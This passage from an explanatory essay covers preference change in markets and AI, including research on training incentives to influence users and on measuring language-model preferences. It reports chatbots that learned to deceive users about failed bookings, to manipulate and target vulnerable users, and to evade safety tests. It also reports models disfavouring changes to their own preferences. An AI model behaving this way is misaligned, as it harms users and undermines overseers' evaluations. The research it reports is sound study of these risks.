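That result depends on the assumption that markets erode goodwill, and the evidence for that assumption is mixed. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, people whose societies were more involved in markets made larger offers to strangers in a bargaining game. Regular trade with strangers may have taught them to treat strangers fairly.

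### Valuing markets for the opportunities they offer

Robert Sugden, one of the economists behind the shaping experiments, thinks markets can be defended even if preferences are unstable. He proposes judging a market by whether people have the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they make a choice, even if their choices do not fit a single ranking.

Suppose a shopper would pay 6 pounds for a jar of olives on Monday, 3 on Tuesday and 6 again on Wednesday, for no reason she could give. A jar costs 4 pounds to supply. Competing shops will sell it for about 4 pounds every day, so she buys one on Monday and Wednesday and none on Tuesday. To measure how much the olives added to her welfare, an economist has to decide what they are really worth to her. Sugden's standard requires only that she could have bought them each day for what they cost to supply. *The opportunity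 criterion* extends this to a whole economy, in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who may not be rational. In equilibrium, the economy meets Sugden's standard. This result can take the place of the first welfare theorem when people have no coherent preferences.

The approach assumes that people regard their future preferences as their own, even if they do not know what those will be or would now prefer different ones. The shopper on Monday therefore has no complaint about what she will be free to do on Tuesday. Sugden describes this view in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, where he answers criticism from Christian Schubert, who wanted to judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replied that most people would choose a well-stocked supermarket for the weekly shop over a small shop full of exotic things they had never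 tried.

Advertising is a harder case. Suppose a drinks firm can spend 10 pence a bottle on a better recipe, for which customers would pay 20 pence more, or on a campaign that makes them willing to pay 50 pence more for the old one. The firm will choose the campaign. Another firm could sell the better recipe, but perhaps nobody will want it after the campaign. People can still buy what they now want, so by Sugden's standard nothing has gone wrong. That standard could justify a ban on false claims, since a customer who believes them does not get the product she thinks she is buying. But it gives no reason to object to an honest campaign that changes what people want, however much more they pay as a result. One advantage of the standard is that regulators do not have to decide which of a person's tastes are authentic.

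Sugden concedes more about habit-forming goods. Some people want others to stop them from consuming something harmful and addictive on impulse, and a market cannot be relied on to provide this. If a smoker pays one firm to keep cigarettes from her, another will sell her some when she craves them. Sugden accepts that such a restraint may work only if the law forbids some voluntary sales, and that the standard may need amending for these cases. He considers them exceptional, but they may be less so for cigarettes, since most American smokers say they want to quit, although wanting to quit is not the same as wanting the law to step in.

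The piano shows a different limit. The shopper's freedom to buy olives takes nothing from anyone, as long as she pays what they cost, but the neighbour's opportunity to play in the evening reduces the tenant's opportunity to have quiet. If the neighbour has the right to play, the tenant must pay at least 12 pounds a month for quiet, and if the tenant has the right to quiet, the neighbour must pay whatever the tenant demands in order to play. Someone still has to decide who should have the right. By July the tenant may no longer care enough to object to a decision that would have seemed unfair in January.

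## What happens when an AI system is trained on preferences it can change

The neighbour with the piano could make playing cheaper by first getting the tenant used to it. An AI system that learns from people's judgements may come to do something similar. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores, and when people supply the scores, changing the people is one way to raise them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a training algorithm treats a high score the same way whether the answer is better or the person scoring it has become easier to please.

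By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a training objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring way of acting changes the preferences used to score it. They measure this change against how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. Influence counts even when it is a side effect that adds nothing to the score.

### A separate score for each state of mind

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a single unchanging formula sets the reward. Carroll and colleagues replace that formula with a family of formulas. Their model has five parts:

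- the possible states of the world
- the person's possible states of mind, which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences
- the actions open to the system
- the probability that an action leads to each new state of the world and each new state of mind
- a reward function for each state of mind

Each reward function scores every step, including steps the person would go through in a different state of mind. For example, a sober man has a view on whether the barman should serve him when he is drunk, and he also has a view on this once he is drunk. A step can therefore have several scores, and the model doesn't specify which to add up.

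In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it shows them, Bob is a believer by the next step. If it does nothing, he is his original self by the next step, even if he had been a believer.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Score from Bob as a believer | +100 | −100 |

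The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, while the believer always wants to see them. So no way of acting is best by both sets of scores. Suppose the system runs for three steps, starting with the original Bob, and either shows him conspiracy theories at every step or never does.

| Whose scores count | Total if it always shows them | Total if it never does |
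|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

When Bob scores each step by the preferences he holds at that step, converting him loses 100 points at first, but as a believer he then awards 100 points at each of the next two steps. Over two steps, influencing him would total 0 points, compared with 20 for not influencing him. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90 points.

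Carroll and colleagues made up these numbers. The example is also at least as much about beliefs as about preferences, since Bob may want the truth throughout and come to think the conspiracy theories are true. The incentive is the same either way, because it depends only on his scores.

Current-self scoring can favour influence even when no version of the person does, so the believer's enjoyment outscoring the original Bob's disgust doesn't show that the system ought to convert him. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person originally gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. Once influenced, they give 25 when it does nothing and 20 when it influences them. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The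 second total is higher only because the influenced person gives higher scores overall. Adding up scores from different selves makes sense only if a point means the same to each of them, which the training does not ensure.

### Who does the scoring in practice

Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come closest to scoring by the current self, because their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement from the viewer as she is at that moment. If the system adds up clicks over months, changes in her taste also affect the total. A system that gets her interested in a subject with a very large supply of videos may collect more clicks than one that serves the tastes she arrived with.

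Feedback that people give afterwards resembles scoring by the final self. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two complete responses and picks one. By then, flattery, an air of authority or a well-hidden mistake in either response may have improved her opinion of it. With this kind of scoring, the system loses no points at first for influencing the person. Even a system that acts only once scores best by converting Bob, because he will judge the result as a believer and give it 100 points, whereas the original Bob would have given 10 for doing nothing.

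Carroll and colleagues call these links to existing practice approximate. The links depend on the assumptions that the system has enough information to tell people's states of mind apart, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers all the states of mind the system will meet. Treating feedback on a chatbot's response as a final-self score also assumes that the reader's mind changes as she reads and then resets before the next response. If these assumptions fail, the system learns a blend of scores from different people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect this accidental blend to weigh those people and states of mind correctly, or to remove the incentive to influence them.

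### Scoring by the person as they were

An apparent solution is to let only the person's initial self score the system. The original Bob gives −300 to a system that converts him, so the system leaves him alone. This is one way to interpret reward modelling, in which engineers first learn what people want and then train a system to provide it.

It works less well if the system first meets Bob when he is already a believer. The believer gives 300 points for three steps of conspiracy theories and −300 for three steps of nothing, so the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob somehow returned to his original views, the highest-scoring response would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will answer as one.

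They describe a milder case with a therapy chatbot. Engineers learn what a user called Charlie wants, then train the chatbot to satisfy those wishes over long simulated conversations. If Charlie initially approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them without it.

In another of their imagined cases, a robot helps a person in a video game about running a kitchen. The person likes finishing soups and also has a taste for one of two jobs, putting onions in pots or carrying plates of soup to the counter. Each time they do one of the jobs, their taste moves halfway towards it. Of the two jobs, they at first like only carrying plates, but each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a person who liked putting onions in pots would have more to enjoy.

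A robot that maximises the current self's score has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up, starts on the onions and comes to like them. A robot that maximises the initial self's score has an incentive to keep the person away from onions altogether, even when adding one to a pot would help the team. Handling a single onion would move the person's taste halfway, and they might then spend time on work their initial self didn't value. Both robots influence the person's behaviour to control their later preferences.

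Scoring an AI system's actions by a person's initial preferences can also lead the system to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would never get round to it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life. By his original preferences, the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it, even though he would by then give each further step a score of −10.

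### Planning less far ahead, or further

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up rewards. Converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, so with current-self scoring, a horizon of two would remove the incentive to convert him. A short horizon can also rule out slow kinds of influence. If changing someone takes ten conversations, training on five will never include the result.

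Long horizons can make influence worthwhile even when it lowers reward at first. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a setting with two reward functions, no randomness, and no way for the person to change back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then under current-self scoring the best-scoring behaviour always includes influence once the horizon is long enough. For example, influence that loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step gives a higher total after a little over 1,000 steps.

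But a short horizon can create an incentive that a longer one would remove. Suppose a reader gives 5 points to a solid news story and 8 to a misleading headline. After clicking on one such headline, she trusts the site less and gives only 1 point to anything it shows her. A system that plans one step ahead picks the headline. A system that plans three steps ahead starts with a news story, because three stories earn 15 points, while starting with the headline earns 8 + 1 + 1, or 10. YouTube tested longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked.

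An AI system can also have an incentive to influence preferences only at medium planning horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third, with the amount falling by one each step and eventually going below zero. After five steps, influence has earned 4 points in total, against 5 for doing nothing. After six, it is ahead by 10 to 6. It stays ahead through the fifteenth step and falls behind at the sixteenth. An engineer who started with a horizon of ten could remove this incentive by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen.

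On real platforms, a system can influence users in many ways at once, so changing how far ahead it looks may remove one kind of influence and introduce another. Looking further ahead might end clickbait but let the system learn that habit-forming videos increase its reward over several weeks.

Engineers also can't always tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender may choose each video separately, without planning, by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last if it shows that video. YouTube was doing this in 2016. The predictions depend on what the system will show next. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on new data, each round improves on the last, and with accurate predictions the system ends up choosing as if it had planned the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove this only for an idealised version of the process. Real platforms also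 filter and reorder their recommendations, and nobody has studied how much that weakens the effect.

### Systems that learned to exploit their users

A training objective can reward a system for changing users' preferences even if the system never learns to do so. Researchers first tested whether systems learn this using simulated recommender systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans simulated a feed of political content and found that the system learned to polarise its users early on, which made them easier to satisfy later. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see, and had a system estimate those tastes and how they change from the users' histories. Because researchers write the rules by which simulated users change, the results show that a learning algorithm can find an opportunity for influence if there is one, but not how often real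 users provide one. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether commercial recommenders had learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends the question to chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies something like a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked. They used 128,000 different conversation openings in four settings.

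| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Is tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
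| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

Few therapy clients would welcome encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which most users gave sensible feedback. A background note described the others as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

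This targeting makes the problem hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, and they showed none for the therapy chatbot that had learned to target 2 per cent of its users. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's test results. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, except in the booking setting, where the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

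These experiments are strong evidence that training on approval can teach a system to exploit the people who give it. They provide less evidence about changing preferences. The simulated therapy clients wanted encouragement from the start, the political users already held their opinions, and the people booking tickets were mostly deceived about a fact. Only the advice setting is close to Bob's case. There, the chatbot influences what an undecided user does, the simulation makes that experience a good one, and the user then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, though they think a system could learn to identify the people it applies to.

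The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable for them to tell whether longer planning makes matters worse. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

Williams and colleagues did not test real people, but they point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that used human evaluators. It found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead the people who check their answers. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge its answer.

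Developers have since used feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on reactions to Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They combined it with a second reward model based on experts' judgements of helpfulness and a third that penalises harmful replies. The heart-predicting model sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users rarely mark refusals with a heart.

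That is a bias in the signal. It isn't evidence that the chatbot changed anyone, but it shows why a heart is an incomplete guide to what someone wants. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A heart given seconds after reading a reply probably reflects short-term wants best. For example, someone who is trying to stop drinking may give a heart to a reply that excuses having a drink tonight.

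*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises training against frozen reward models because it treats the world as if it never responds. Collecting people's new reactions would update the reward model. But if months with a flattering chatbot had made people like flattery more, the updated model would reward flattery even more.

### Assistants that hold users to their past

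An AI system can influence users' preferences without gaining anything from it. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants draw users towards an outdated picture of those users' values while the users try to adapt to changing conditions, as people had to when farming gave way to industry.

Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that would suit current conditions best. In each step,

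change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how quickly the user adapts to conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. Suppose E moves steadily in one direction by v per step. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind.

If M is to move by v per step, then λ × (V − M) must equal v, so the assistant's picture lags behind the user by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user backwards by α × v/λ in each step. The user still has to move forwards by v, so adaptation must supply both amounts:

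w × (E − V) = v + αv/λ.

Dividing by w gives the distance between the user and the values that would suit conditions:

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw).

Take v as 0.002 and w as 0.05, on a scale where values run from −1 to 1.

| Strength of the pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.240 |

An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1, the simulations' default settings, doubles the lag. Updating its picture five times as fast removes most of the extra lag. These figures apply only to steady drift. The simulations followed 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, and conditions moved by 0.002 per step in random directions. Many of those movements cancel out, so the table does not give the lags in the simulations.

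Users in this model have little reason to notice the problem. They rely on an assistant less when its picture of them seems out of date, but the gap between user and picture is v/λ. A stronger pull leaves both further behind current conditions without changing that gap. With λ at 0.1, the gap is 0.02, and by Tomašev and colleagues' formula the user still turns to the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time. Even if the gap were larger, a flattering assistant could conceal it.

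After a very large, sudden shift in conditions in the simulations, users with a weak pull (α of 0.1) soon recovered, while users with a strong pull (0.5) were still far from the new conditions when the run ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped. In the two equations above, however, even these users would eventually reach the new conditions, because once conditions stop moving, the assistant's picture catches up and the pull disappears. A user covers half the distance to the new conditions in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with the weak pull and 80 with the strong one. Lock-in in this model only delays change, whereas the system that wanted Bob to stay a believer would actively undo it. Delay can still do lasting damage if the next shift comes before people have recovered from the last.

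The model can also let people's values affect the conditions they live in, for instance through the laws they support. If institutions move towards people's average values at speed k, conditions drift at

v / (1 + (k/w) × (1 + α/λ)).

Without assistants, they move at half of v when k equals w, because institutions wait for people who are still catching up. With assistants, they move at a third of v when α also equals λ, because the assistants slow down their users, who then slow down everyone's institutions.

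Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, any increase in the assistant's pull makes people worse off, but much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. The assistant's estimate of the user's values is an average of their past values, so it can only pull them backwards. The model measures people's success by how close they are to E, so a backward pull always makes them worse off. If the assistant instead detected which way its user was moving and drew them towards the values they would hold in five steps' time, then with α at 0.1 it would supply half of the movement the user needs. The lag would be 0.02, half of what it would be with no assistant.

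The direction of change also matters. If conditions were drifting towards cruelty, a lag would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the erosion of human rights as an example of change that a stronger attachment to past values might resist. Their result is best taken as a warning that slow updating is harmful if assistants do draw people towards their past and if the changes those people face are worth adapting to.

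They propose an assistant that relaxes its pull when its user has fallen behind. In their simulations, this works properly only if the assistant also updates its picture faster. Otherwise the assistant, still relying on an old picture, draws the user back as soon as the pull returns. A real assistant would also need to know something about E to tell that its user had fallen behind.

This model can't capture one danger of faster updating, because the assistants in it don't maximise anything. An assistant that always works from its user's latest preferences comes close to scoring outcomes by what the user's current self wants. If developers then train it to maximise approval over a long period, it has the same incentive to change its user's preferences as the system that converted Bob had.

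## Whether AI systems have preferences stable enough to model

Psychologists and economists ask people which of two things they would choose, then check whether they give the same answer when the question changes. Researchers now do the same with language models. In this work, a model that picks tea over coffee nine times in ten prefers tea, whether or not it experiences anything.

Developers usually leave a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, unchanged between releases. Until they retrain it, the same text has the same chance of producing each answer next year as today. A model would therefore pass almost any test of stability over time that used identical wording. Its answers vary because the software picks words partly at random, and because different wording or an earlier exchange changes the odds. It is harder to establish whether its answers to many different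 questions reflect a single preference ranking.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of events by replying "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each option.

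They then looked for scores that would reproduce those results. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. Whenever the question comes up, each outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread, and the higher draw wins. The chance of choosing x over y is therefore

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both spreads are 0.5, the chance is about 80 per cent. Apart from the shape of the noise, this is how engineers fit a reward model to people's choices.

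Mazeika and colleagues fitted scores to models' choices between some pairs of outcomes and found that the scores predicted the models' choices between other pairs, more accurately for more capable models. The scores would not have done so if the models had answered each question arbitrarily. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

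Other results supported the same conclusion. Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country and compared the curves. For example, if a is 1 for both countries and b differs by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b count as much as one life in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

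### When "no preference" is one of the answers

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o the question about lives again, using 11 countries and two answer scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country, it again valued lives unequally. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

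Forced choices can reveal a consistent ranking, but not whether the model would give up anything to get what it ranks higher. Someone who must call a coin toss and always says "heads" is consistent without caring about heads. A neutral option lets a model register indifference, but training may have taught it that neutrality is the proper answer to a question about the worth of lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright. GPT-4o's answers fit either a slight but real bias or a habit of breaking ties in a certain way, and the two can't be distinguished using either forced choices or a scale with a neutral option.

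Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 language models gave neutral answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of questions about their stated preferences when they could say that they had no preference or that it depended.

Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than countries typically differ. In another test, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Requiring an explanation before the rating changed the models' apparent preferences on several dimensions. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", which is close to what Slovic says of people.

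Mazeika and colleagues' averages partly hide such effects. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes, because each option would win half the time. Averaging across layouts is a reasonable way to test for an underlying ranking, but a user sees the question in only one layout.

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) argues that a designer who wants to use a model's judgements in place of human ones should ask whether the model is less consistent than the people it would replace.

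### Newer models, and more than one ranking

Newer models have also been found to have coherent preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which used choices between assets with different returns and risks, also broadly supports treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences.

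But a ranking can correctly predict which option usually wins and still be wrong about how often it wins. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the frequencies. Under that explanation, if A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. They had seven open models compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might kill, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Nearly every combination of model and task broke the rule by more than noise could explain, and violations remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of options fixed.

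Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three, so its combined choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had about 3.9 equally common rankings, while Gemma 4 31B had one. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B had about 3.1. Multiple rankings don't establish that a model has several systems of value, because OLMo 3 7B appeared to have 4.9 when comparing city populations, which have only one correct order. At least some of the extra rankings may come from patchy knowledge, and the method becomes less reliable at around five rankings.

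A single utility function therefore predicts fairly well which of two very different outcomes a model will usually choose, but it predicts a single answer to a user less well, especially when the options are close in utility.

### What a model will do for what it prefers

Coherent answers would matter more if they predicted other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman had the seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked highly and another for an outcome it ranked low. Other language models then judged each pair without knowing which outcome each version supported.

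Across 8,400 pairs, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. The prize did have some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time.

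The result shows that a high position in the ranking gives these models no extra reason to write well. The rankings may still be meaningful, because someone who would rather save dogs than cats might write equally good essays for either charity. In a related 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

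In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested what models chose to do. They first asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. Each model then moved around a virtual building with four rooms of letters. The letters in one room were about the model's stated interests, while those in the other three rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model, respectively.

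In some sessions, the models paid 20 coins to enter the room of favourite topics and 2 to enter the room of criticism. In others, they earned 2 coins for entering the room of favourite topics and 20 for the room of criticism. The table shows the average number of letters read over ten sessions.

| Model | Condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 |
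| | Favourite room costs most | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| | Favourite room pays least | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No coins | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| | Favourite room costs most | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| | Favourite room pays least | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4's behaviour matched its stated interests in all three conditions, but only narrowly when letters of criticism earned more coins. Sonnet 4 abandoned its favourite topics to earn coins. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference among topics even without coins, and read 5.8 letters of criticism per session when those earned the most.

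The researchers gave the models no reason to save or spend coins and never said what a coin was worth. A model that collected them may have been following a familiar pattern from games, so the test doesn't show how many coins a conversation is worth to a model. Sonnet 4 also kept getting stuck in loops when rooms cost money. The letters in the favourite room were about topics the models had just named, so a trained habit of writing about consciousness could produce both the stated interest and the choice of room. When Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire on well-being, trivial changes to the prompt, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word, generally altered the answers.

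*Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of what its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview prefers, describes pairwise choices among 3,600 artificial tasks. In every model tested, the best predictors of choice were how helpful, how harmless and how difficult a task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than the other models did, and was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that allow more independence. Developers train for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a preference for them may show only that the training worked, but the source of the preference for independence is less obvious.

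These models' self-reports are weaker evidence. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Mythos Preview warned in 83 per cent of cases that training might have made its self-reports unreliable. Training may have produced that warning too.

### When in training a model's values settle

Developers first teach a language model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it on comparisons between answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced when four small Llama and Qwen models acquired their views. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

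Most of the change came early in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, hardly affected neutrality but raised support by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, as 72.3 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so they may set a model's values without meaning to.

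Later training on comparisons between better and worse answers changed little. Bhatia and colleagues used two standard collections in which the two answers usually take the same side and differ in style, so they had another language model write pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With these pairs, the results depended on the training method. The classic method, which uses a reward model and penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, still moved support for immigration by no more than two points. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, moved it a great deal, especially towards views the model already tended to express.

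These were small models, and expressing a stance in an answer differs from choosing between outcomes. But Google DeepMind found something similar in its large models. Its researchers fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash without the later stages of training, and these closely matched the released versions on tests of safety-related behaviour, such as cheating on tasks. The researchers do not claim that this holds for other model families.

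An economist who studies one release can therefore treat its trained tendencies as fixed, but should measure them again in each new release. They may change abruptly from one release to the next because the developer chose training data without considering its effect on the model's preferences.

### Long conversations and other agents

A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour during a conversation, because each answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation. After about ten minutes in the virtual building, Sonnet 4 often stopped reading letters and wrote one philosophical diary entry after another. The software supplied only the last 100 actions, so the model may simply have lost track of the unread letters. Tagliabue and Dung also mention what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss attractor state". When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without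 a task, they tended to start discussing consciousness and then spiritual themes.

Neither case shows that a preference changed. Each copy may have had the same leaning from the start, and the other's replies may have amplified it. To test for a change, researchers could fit a model's utilities, expose it to a long conversation or to other agents, and fit them again using unrelated choices. A change would normally end with the conversation, unless the system kept notes or developers trained it on the transcript.

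AI agents can also adapt to one another without any change in what they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Each program's goal could stay fixed while it adjusted to the other's behaviour.

Hadfield and Koh also describe agents whose preferences change during a game, sometimes because the agents choose to change them. An agent might adopt new preferences because acting on them later would better achieve what it wants now. In the earlier game with 10 pounds, a selfish agent can expect an offer of only 2. If it rewrites itself to hate unfair offers, and the proposer can read its code, it will get 5. People can rarely prove that they have changed in this way, but software may be able to. The new preference can also leave the agent with nothing, because the agent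 would now refuse 2 pounds from a proposer who could not read its code.

The people who deploy AI agents can choose their agents' preferences for the same reason. If two owners send agents to split 10 pounds, and each owner has made their agent refuse less than 6, there will be no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which owners destroy the gains they were competing for.

Mazeika and colleagues also ask whether AI agents will let people change their preferences. They included outcomes in which the model's own ranking of two events would later be reversed. The larger the model, the more its choices went against big reversals. A model may therefore prefer to keep its current preferences, though this does not show that models resist retraining.

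### AI that wants to serve

Tagliabue and Dung suggest that preference satisfaction could be a measure of welfare for AI systems, if AI systems can have welfare at all. But if satisfying an AI system's preferences were all we owed it, whoever trains the system could meet that obligation by giving it preferences that are easy to satisfy. A company could train its system to want only to process invoices, and would then owe it no rest, variety or say in its work.

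This resembles adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have, except that the invoice system never had a different preference to give up.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making artificial people who want to serve, notably in *Designing People to Serve* (2012). An artificial person who truly loves doing laundry, for example, does what it wants without being forced. People did not choose their basic desires either, since these came from evolution and upbringing, yet we don't think parents are victims because evolution made them want to care for their children. Nor can the launderer complain that its maker deprived it of a better life, because a being with quite different desires would have been someone else. Petersen's argument does not excuse brainwashing, because brainwashing overrides the desires of someone who already exists.

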